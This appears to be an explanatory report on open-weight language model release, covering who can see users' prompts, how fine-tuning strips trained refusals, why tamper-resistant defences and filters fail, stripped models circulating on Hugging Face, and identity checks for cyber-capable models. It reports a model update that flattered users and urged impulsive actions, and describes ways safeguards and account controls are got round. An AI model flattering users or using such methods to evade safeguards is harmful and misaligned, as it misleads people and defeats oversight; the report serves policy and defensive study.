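# Releasing open-weight language models to unidentified users: misuse, monitoring and privacy

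## What open-weight release means and who can see the users

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download. People can then run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. Most users instead send their text through a website or an app to a model that stays on a company's servers. Where the model runs largely determines who else can see what someone does with it.

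In *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) credits Meta with helping to popularise open-weight language models through Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek with bringing new attention to them in early 2025. The releases of late 2026 come from several countries. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, put its flagship on the hosting platform Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released GLM-5.3 in August. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and its comparison charts list five further open-weight rivals, including Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral and Inkling 2 Small from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab (Amazon, 2026).

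The gap between these models and the best closed ones depends on the test. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The gap is much wider on Amazon's private software tasks: 58.6% for Kimi, 65.4% for Ergo and 85.3% for Opus 5.5. These figures deserve some caution, since Amazon built Ergo, set the test and is a large investor in Anthropic.

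### Weights, prompts and safeguards

A language model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights.

A prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's question, any document the user pastes in, the earlier conversation, and often instructions from the operator that the user doesn't see. A computer turns the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights and gets a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, appends it and repeats. This procedure doesn't need a connection to the developer. But the computer running the model ordinarily has to hold the prompt in readable form, so whoever controls that computer can read the prompt.

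Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives a harmless example. The company wanted a version of its Inkling model that never uses the letter "e", which prompting could not reliably achieve. It asked Inkling to write the training data and run the fine-tuning job, and the resulting model produced text without the letter.

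Developers use similar training to make a model decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon. These refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but further fine-tuning can remove them. An outside filter is a separate program that checks the prompt before the model processes it, or the answer before the user sees it. A company that hosts a model can use filters, usage limits and account bans, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

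### Open weights, open source and free of charge

News reports and politicians often call open-weight models "open source". Even the Chinese technology site that reported Z.ai's release used the Chinese term for it in the headline, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition for software, asks for a good deal more of an AI system. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires three things:

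- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that developers cannot lawfully share medical records and some copyrighted material, so they may provide a detailed description instead. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia and OLMo, two models built by non-profit research groups, met it, but Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although both can be downloaded.

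Open-weight releases tend to lack detail about the training data, and Inkling is an example. Its weights are public, but in the passage Willison quotes, the company describes the data as little more than "publicly available content obtained from the open internet", public repositories and datasets from third parties. Nobody could use that description to rebuild the model or check whose personal information went into it.

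Licences also differ. The Open Source Initiative's definition lets people use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". GLM-5.3's licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, but IT之家 reports that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before it offers the model to others as a service. This condition will affect very few users, but it still looks incompatible with the definition.

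A model's price is also separate from whether its weights are open. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and an API is a connection through which other programs can use the model). Anyone with enough hardware can run the same weights without paying Moonshot for each token. Many closed models are free to use within limits, but their users receive only the answers, not the weights.

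### Why developers give weights away

The fullest recent list of benefits is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Z.ai releases open-weight models, so it has an interest in the list being long, but most of the items are easy to defend.

Research probably benefits most clearly from open weights, because scientists who study how a model works inside need the weights, and an API does not supply them. Outsiders can also test a developer's claims on a copy that the developer cannot change. They cannot reproduce the training without the data and code, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, so open weights provide only part of what "openness" suggests.

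Open weights also let users keep their data under local control. A hospital or law firm can process documents on its own premises, and a user with a poor connection can work offline. Amazon reports that customers want open weights because they can run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Users can also adapt a model to a language or profession that its developer has neglected.

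The argument from competition is that open weights benefit both the public and developers. They let smaller firms build products without first training a model, which spreads control beyond a handful of companies. They also help developers such as Moonshot cope with limited computing capacity. Demand for its earlier Kimi K3 was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within three days, Krywko reports, and American export controls limit the chips it can get. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that open weights let Moonshot draw on computing capacity that other companies have already built. Moonshot still sells access itself.

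The last benefit is that security teams can adapt a model to look for flaws in their own software, or to respond to an attack, without sending details of their systems to an outside company or depending on one supplier. Attackers can use the same capability, so the size of this benefit depends on whether defenders or attackers use it better.

### The range of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed (nobody outside the company can use it), gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open (the data and code are also public). More open releases let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but give its developer less control over risks.

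In a staged release, a developer moves a model along this gradient over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between releases. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a quicker version. In early November, customers could use and fine-tune the model only on the company's servers, and the company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives irreversibility as the reason for releasing in steps. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall copies that other people hold.

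A developer may also lose control of when its weights are released. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

For language models in 2026, five forms of access matter most.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who can read the prompts | Who knows the user's identity | Can anyone withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
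| Closed hosted model, paid | The developer and any hosting partner | The company running the model | That company, as far as account and payment details are genuine | Yes, by closing the account |
| Free hosted model | The developer or another host | The company running the model | Perhaps nobody: the company may have only an email or network address | Yes, but the user may open a new account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider, including the customer's altered version | The provider, which can also read the training examples | The provider, through the customer's account | Yes, unless the customer can download the altered version |
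| Gated download | The developer, approved users and anyone they pass a copy to | Whoever runs the copy | The developer or hosting platform has what the applicant entered, and nothing on later recipients | Only for future downloads |
| Unrestricted download | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Perhaps nobody | No |

Being able to read prompts is different from knowing who wrote them. The operator of a free chatbot may hold months of someone's conversations without a verified name. A developer that gates downloads of its model may have the user's name but no conversations. Solaiman considers such gates an unreliable technical barrier, because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot see this happen, but she thinks they are still some obstacle.

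### One medical letter, three routes

Suppose a woman pastes a cardiologist's letter about her father into a language model and types "summarise this medical letter".

On the first route, she runs a small open-weight model on her own laptop. The hosting platform may have recorded the download when she got the model. A program loads the weights into memory, processes the letter and prints a summary, all of which works without an internet connection. The developer does not learn that she has asked anything, let alone what is in the letter. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Krywko's article that users of models with an opaque history might not know whether their data goes back to someone. A file of weights cannot send data by itself, but the software used with it can, so her privacy also depends on that software.

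In the second route, she sends the letter to an inference provider, a company that runs other developers' models for customers. The model is the same, and the summary is about the same. The letter passes through the provider's computers, and the provider has her account details and perhaps her credit card details, while the model's developer still sees nothing. The provider can keep or delete the text, filter requests, limit how many she sends, and block her.

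If she uses the model developer's free app instead, the letter goes directly to the developer, which may store the text and train later models on it, depending on its terms. She has also sent her father's diagnosis along with her question, even though he never opened the app.

Users can commonly run an open-weight model themselves or use it through a hosted service. For example, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for its model on Hugging Face, has instructions for running the model locally and links to inference providers and a hosted chat.

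If the user instead asks for a convincing phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords, the company running the developer's app could notice the request, refuse it and close the account. An inference provider could do the same if it chose to look. Nobody can do this when the model runs on the user's laptop, because the text never reaches anyone else's machine, which is also what kept the father's diagnosis private. A company that can spot the phishing request can also read the letter. It could reduce the loss of privacy by scanning prompts automatically and deleting them soon afterwards, though the user would have to trust it to do so.

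People with something to hide will run the model on their own laptop if they can. A developer that publishes its weights and monitors its own app therefore mainly sees users who don't mind being monitored or haven't thought about it.

Not everyone who can download an open-weight model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) centres on the distinction between release, meaning that a component is available, and access, meaning that people have the hardware, software and skill to use it. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek derived from its larger R1 runs on a personal computer. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, needed at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stored at one byte per weight, would fill twenty of the larger chips priced in the paper. Those chips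 would cost about $640,000, and running the model would also require working memory. Compression can lower that figure, often at some loss of quality.

A closed model with a simple interface can reach far more people, including dangerous ones. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) cites the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 and had used ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a hosted service, so its operator could see the prompts. This is only one case, but it shows that being able to read prompts does not guarantee that anyone will intervene.

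For now, people who run a model on a laptop mostly have to use a weaker one. Anyone who wants the strongest open weights without buying the hardware has to rent machines from a cloud company, which knows who pays, or use an inference provider, which can read the prompts. With the largest models, the companies that can notice misuse, and read private text such as medical letters, often had no part in the decision to release the weights.

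## Which safeguards still work once weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up three kinds of control over it:

- enforcement: making users keep the safeguards switched on;
- observation: seeing what people do with the model;
- recall: withdrawing the model, or replacing it with a corrected version.

Inference providers can make up for the first two losses among their own customers, but recall is harder to replace. A hosting platform can delete a model's page, which makes the model harder to get. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the options for detecting misuse, improving safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing a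 model as "lost permanently" after release. That is accurate for private copies but too strong for copies that a company hosts for others.

### A faulty update, with and without recall

OpenAI used all three kinds of control within a week in April 2025. On Thursday 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Tests before launch had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's response. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was behaving badly. That night they changed the hidden instructions that accompany users' prompts, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took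 about 24 hours.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could remove the model's refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. If gpt-oss-120b had shipped with the same fault as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could not have watched people use it on their own machines, so it would have depended on outsiders to report the problem. It could have written better instructions and published corrected weights, but it could not have added the instructions to anyone's copy or made anyone switch to the new weights. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so this is not a count of users, but there are clearly far too many copies to track down.

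Some users see it as an advantage that developers can't recall open weights. AISI notes that open weights give people a dependable base that a provider can't change or retire. A hospital that has tested one version of a model can keep running that version, whereas ChatGPT's users had no say in when OpenAI released the flattering update or withdrew it.

### Why filters disappear and refusals wear off

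Developers can publish an external filter alongside the weights, but nobody who downloads the weights has to install it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes such filters as useful for people who deploy a model, but not as a defence against changes to the weights. A business that runs a public chatbot will usually want a filter to avoid embarrassing output.

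Trained refusals come with the download, but they are fragile because the effects of safety training are shallow. A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict trillions of fragments of text, and safety training is a much shorter stage that follows. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for the shallow effects: safety training mostly shapes the first few fragments of an answer, it depends on a small share of the weights, and further training tends to pull the model back towards what it learned in pretraining. These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes.

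Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) studied models that initially complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the models complied with more than 52% of the requests, even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, became less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, film-review sentiment or computer code.

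A company could fine-tune a model on its own paperwork, weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and publish the result. *Unforgotten Safety* treats this as a problem of forgetting, and adapts methods that help a model keep old skills while it learns new ones. These methods help only people who want to preserve the refusals. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for the public should still retest its refusals, because the developer's published results describe the original weights.

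Deliberately removing refusals works even better. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the worst that an attacker might do with it. Further training brought refusals close to 0% while general ability held up (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

### The gap grows with the size of the model

Removing refusals matters more when the model knows more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate those capabilities by multiplying two numbers:

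effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions are mostly harmless, so models seldom refuse them. The compliance rate comes from a different set of questions that openly ask for help with attacks.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance changed enormously. Models with safeguards typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and stripped models with up to 95%. If a small and a large model both complied at that top rate, their scores would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards on, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. (Llama 3.3 70B was an exception,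 because it complied more often to begin with.)

A developer that tests only the version it plans to release would therefore see roughly the same low risk at every model size, even as the risk from a copy with its safeguards removed grew.

The score is crude. A model that knew nothing and guessed at random would get a quarter of the four-option questions right, so it would score about 0.24 if it complied with 95% of requests. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that models may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes, in which case the score is too high. The results come from only two model families, both old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the findings that larger models know more and that stripping leaves the knowledge in place probably apply to newer models, unless those store knowledge quite differently.

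### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One approach trains the model while simulating attacks on it, so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Another, called unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers tried. Dombrowski and colleagues note that other researchers later tested this kind of safeguard and found it relatively brittle.

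Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed independent tests and found that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. In each step, a computer runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes developers less willing to use them.

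Several hundred training steps are very little work. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a model that resisted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes of computing and tens of dollars. The cost rises with model size, and the attacker also needs suitable training data and some technical skill. But someone who has already rented the machines, written the code and completed 100 steps can run a few thousand more just by waiting, so a defence that requires ten times as many steps may add very little to the attacker's expense.

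Results from 2026 do little to change this. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports attacks that, without any fine-tuning, raised the success rate of harmful requests against recently proposed defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Judging by its title, an October paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), identifies a further limit on what erasing information can guarantee.

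*Preemptive LLM Unlearning* explores whether a developer can release a model that remains useful for ordinary purposes but cannot later learn one designated skill, even from new data. This is more ambitious than most earlier defences, which try to preserve a model's refusals. If this worked, it would protect against attackers who bring their own training data. Given how earlier defences have fared, tests by outsiders will be the best evidence of whether it does.

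### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most durable safeguard so far is to filter the training data, because an attacker can recover less about a subject the model was never trained on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but the training data for some excluded most material related to biological threats.

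The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for words from a specialist list, such as "pathogen". It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which let through about 92% of the pretraining text. A small language model then read the remaining documents and judged whether they contained the unwanted material. Together the two stages used less than 1% as much computation as the training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, including a good deal of harmless biology.

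The researchers checked the result with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall noticeably.

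The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this training, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the strongest of the added safeguards. This second result deserves more attention than it gets, because most users do harmless fine-tuning.

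The whole attack, at ten thousand steps, took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing is cheap, and suggest that good training data may be the main obstacle. The WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data would slow attackers much. One reason it might not is that other models can produce training material. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning* cites research suggesting that even answers from models with safeguards can help draw out harmful abilities in another model.

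The main weakness of filtering is that users can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, the attacker could find it without a model. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their own field, and a model that knows the field might have the same advantage over one that doesn't. They knew of no direct test on large models. Such a test would be more useful now than when *Deep Ignorance*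 appeared, because models increasingly work as agents that search the web and read documents on their own.

The experiment itself is also limited because its models were small, had no training as chatbots and scored only just over 50% on the original biology test without filtering. Nobody can infer from them how a filter would perform on a model with hundreds of times as many parameters.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers some evidence on size, although its largest model was even smaller. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep medical knowledge out while preserving biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing it from a model people actually use would hurt, for example, someone who wants a summary of her father's cardiology letter. Their best method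 blanked out individual medical words and phrases instead of deleting whole documents.

Filtering the training data became more effective as the models grew. On medical text, the largest model trained with word-by-word filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. With a filter that removed whole documents, the difference was about 30 times. Filtering also slightly reduced ability in biology, a closely related subject.

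Filtering's advantage under attack varied more. To restore the lost medical ability, an attacker needed 13 times as much text against the best filter as against a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much against the document filter. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents and found a far larger advantage over its own comparison methods. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and how they measure recovery, so the general claim that filtering lasts longer is more reliable than any specific multiple.

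By contrast, reducing the biology data used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss seems to have achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous text and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, after training both to stop refusing. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as expected from its general ability.

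This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to. A model trained on half a dataset still has many chances to learn the same fact, while the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything that mentioned the subject. The comparison with o4-mini is also loose, since the two models may differ in other ways. Still, the finding shows that a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data is not very informative unless the developer also reports how much it removed and tests the result. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often leave such details out.

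Filtering seems to work for bodies of specialised knowledge, such as virology, but it has not worked well for general tendencies such as abusive language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A phishing email, for example, requires no rare facts, only the ability to write a plausible message. Computer security is harder still, because attackers and defenders use largely the same knowledge. A developer that sells its model for cyber defence can hardly remove that material.

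### Do imperfect safeguards still stop unskilled users?

Defenders of built-in safeguards reasonably reply that most people never alter a model, and that many would-be wrongdoers lack the skill or patience to do so. A refusal may deter them, and it also protects people who stumble into a harmful request.

The skill needed to remove a model's refusals is a weaker safeguard now that users can download models others have already modified. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Other accounts had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. With merged models and datasets, the total came to 12,360 repositories. Because these copies remain, deleting an original does little to reduce supply. Production rose from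 about 89 originals a month to about 338 in late 2025, when a new tool automated the work.

An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The platform had flagged only 16.52% of them. The two counts can't be used to show a trend because their definitions and search methods differ. 10a Labs classified its results with a single pass of a language model and didn't check them against human judgement. It counted repositories, some of which may contain the same weights, and did not cover other hosting platforms or private copies. The totals are uncertain, but even if half of the entries were mistakes, a beginner would have thousands of models to choose from.

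Using a stripped model takes little more skill than using any other local model. Around 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found were for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on ordinary laptops. Some people offer stripped models through chatbots in messaging apps, and at least one company sells access to them online, so a user may not need to download anything. Of 1,643 public software projects built on these models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as openly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate uses, such as security testing or adult fiction. These figures don't measure harm, which depends on what people do with the models.

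Refusals still cause some inconvenience, because a user has to know that stripped versions exist, find one and trust a stranger's file. The versions that run on a laptop are also weaker than the best open models and, by the logic of the safety gap, have less dangerous knowledge to give. Stripping is often incomplete. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. These obstacles probably stop some impulsive misuse, particularly by people who would give up after one refusal, but they are unlikely to stop anyone prepared to spend an evening searching.

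The case for safeguards is much stronger when the aim is to prevent accidents. When a teenager uses a school's chatbot, or a customer types something alarming into a shop's help page, the model's operator wants the safeguards to work. The operator can keep the filter on, choose a version that still refuses harmful requests, and repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. It hardly matters to these users that a determined attacker could remove the safeguards in an hour. A developer that left them out because they can be removed would expose the public to harm for no benefit.

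## How a provider could know who its users are

Refusals and filters depend on what a user types, but an honest user and a criminal often type the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who wants to break in through them. A provider that knows who is asking can, in principle, help the programmer and turn the thief away.

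"Knowing the user" can mean four things. A provider may have a name that someone typed into a form. It may have checked that name against a passport or a company register. It may have billing details, such as a credit card or an account with a cloud company. Or it may have only a history of what the account has done, without a name.

| What the provider has | What it can prevent | How it helps afterwards | How people get round it |
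|---|---|---|---|
| A self-declared name | Some casual misuse | Gives investigators an email address to follow up | False details, or a copy from someone who has already downloaded the model |
| A verified identity | Access by people who fail the check or won't risk taking it | Points to a real person or company | Stolen or borrowed accounts, and insiders |
| A payment or cloud account | Some mass sign-ups, because each account costs money | Links accounts that share a card, and gives police a billing record | Stolen cards and keys, and resellers |
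| Behaviour without a name | Further misuse, once the provider spots a pattern and closes the account | Links accounts that act alike | New accounts, or work split between several providers |

### A name on a form

Hosting platforms mostly rely on the names users give them. On Hugging Face, a developer can require people to request access before they download a model. Users then agree to share their username and email address, and the developer can ask for more information (Hugging Face's *Gated models*). The platform grants access to individuals, not to whole organisations. Meta's *Hugging Face*, a guide to downloading its Llama models, describes a slower process in which applicants enter their details, accept the licence and wait up to a few days while Meta reviews the information.

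A form that asks for an email address deters only people who are easily put off, because anyone can open a new account in a minute. It is still modestly useful, because the developer can write to the people who filled it in if it finds a fault in the model, and someone who has accepted a licence is easier to sue for breaking it.

Copying is a bigger problem than false names, as Meta found in 2023. That February it announced the first LLaMA models and offered the weights to researchers, whom it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta could not use its list of approved researchers to find everyone who now had a copy. In July it released Llama 2 to nearly anyone who would accept the licence.

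### A passport for the riskiest work

Developers of closed models went much further in 2026, mainly for computer security. OpenAI began verifying the identity of individual security workers in February. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. By August the scheme had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for jobs such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

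The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as ways around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI controls access through identity verification, monitoring and signed declarations about the work, and since September it has required hardware security keys on individual accounts. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI also held back the most advanced hacking functions of its newer GPT-6 Astra and planned to open them to trusted Daybreak users later.

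OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists three things the company needs to know: who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. A passport establishes only the first, so a security consultant who has proved her identity can still use the model to attack a company that never hired her.

Anthropic started with a list of partners. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). In October it opened a broader scheme to applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

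- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations. An individual must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. They must run background checks on staff and can have up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

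Organisations must supply a legal name, address and registration number, and anyone who uses Claude through a cloud company must link that cloud account. Anthropic also keeps data from users in the scheme to watch for misuse, but exempts some organisations. The scheme therefore combines all four kinds of knowledge.

Even so, vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that only its approved staff get access. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, described a group of outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that access, together with leaked information about Anthropic's practices, to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. As in the LLaMA leak, the outsiders got in through a trusted insider, but they reached a hosted model rather than a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could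 still shut them out.

### What accounts have revealed and hidden

Companies' reports on the misuse of their own services show what account-level knowledge can achieve. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Nobody knows how many similar users the companies missed, so these figures can't give a detection rate.

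Account details are most useful when combined with other evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Evidence can also come from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and uncovered a group in Cambodia that ran investment and romance scams.

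What users type often reveals more about who they are than their sign-up details do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts whose users posed as ordinary people on social media. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but the users reached them through VPNs, services that hide where a connection comes from. One group had uploaded its own work reports, from which OpenAI concluded that its members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI could not establish who employed the other group. It banned both, since a provider can close an account for how it is used without knowing who is using it.

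Stolen accounts are harder to deal with, because the name the provider has is the victim's. Customers' software identifies itself to Anthropic with an API key, a long password that businesses sometimes leave exposed in published code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Verifying the victim's identity more carefully would not have helped. Replacing keys often is a more relevant defence. Anthropic's verification scheme requires organisations to do this at least every seven days, and from 15 December even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

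Resellers also hide users from providers. Anthropic found that an account its systems had initially treated as one user was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account had been opened with a randomly generated email address, and within days the customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

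Some operations open too many accounts for bans to keep up. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so its claim about the motive deserves some caution, but the move between pools shows that a ban does little to stop someone who has thousands of accounts in reserve.

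Document checks can also fail to identify the person using an account. Anthropic describes criminals who tricked victims into completing a genuine identity check on a lookalike site, then took over the verified session and used the account themselves.

Some evidence suggests that tighter access reduces misuse. Anthropic's report covering December 2025 to August 2026 includes only one case with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that case involved copying the model's abilities. But Fable was on general sale for part of that time, behind strong filters, so identity checks can't fully explain the low number. The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic found.

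Each company sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. If one stage runs on a downloaded model, there is no account to examine for that stage. OpenAI's June report says that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own machines.

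### Licences that identify the host

A developer that publishes weights can still try to learn which companies offer its model to the public. Moonshot lets anyone download, alter and use Kimi K3, but a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Companies of any size can use the model internally without this agreement.

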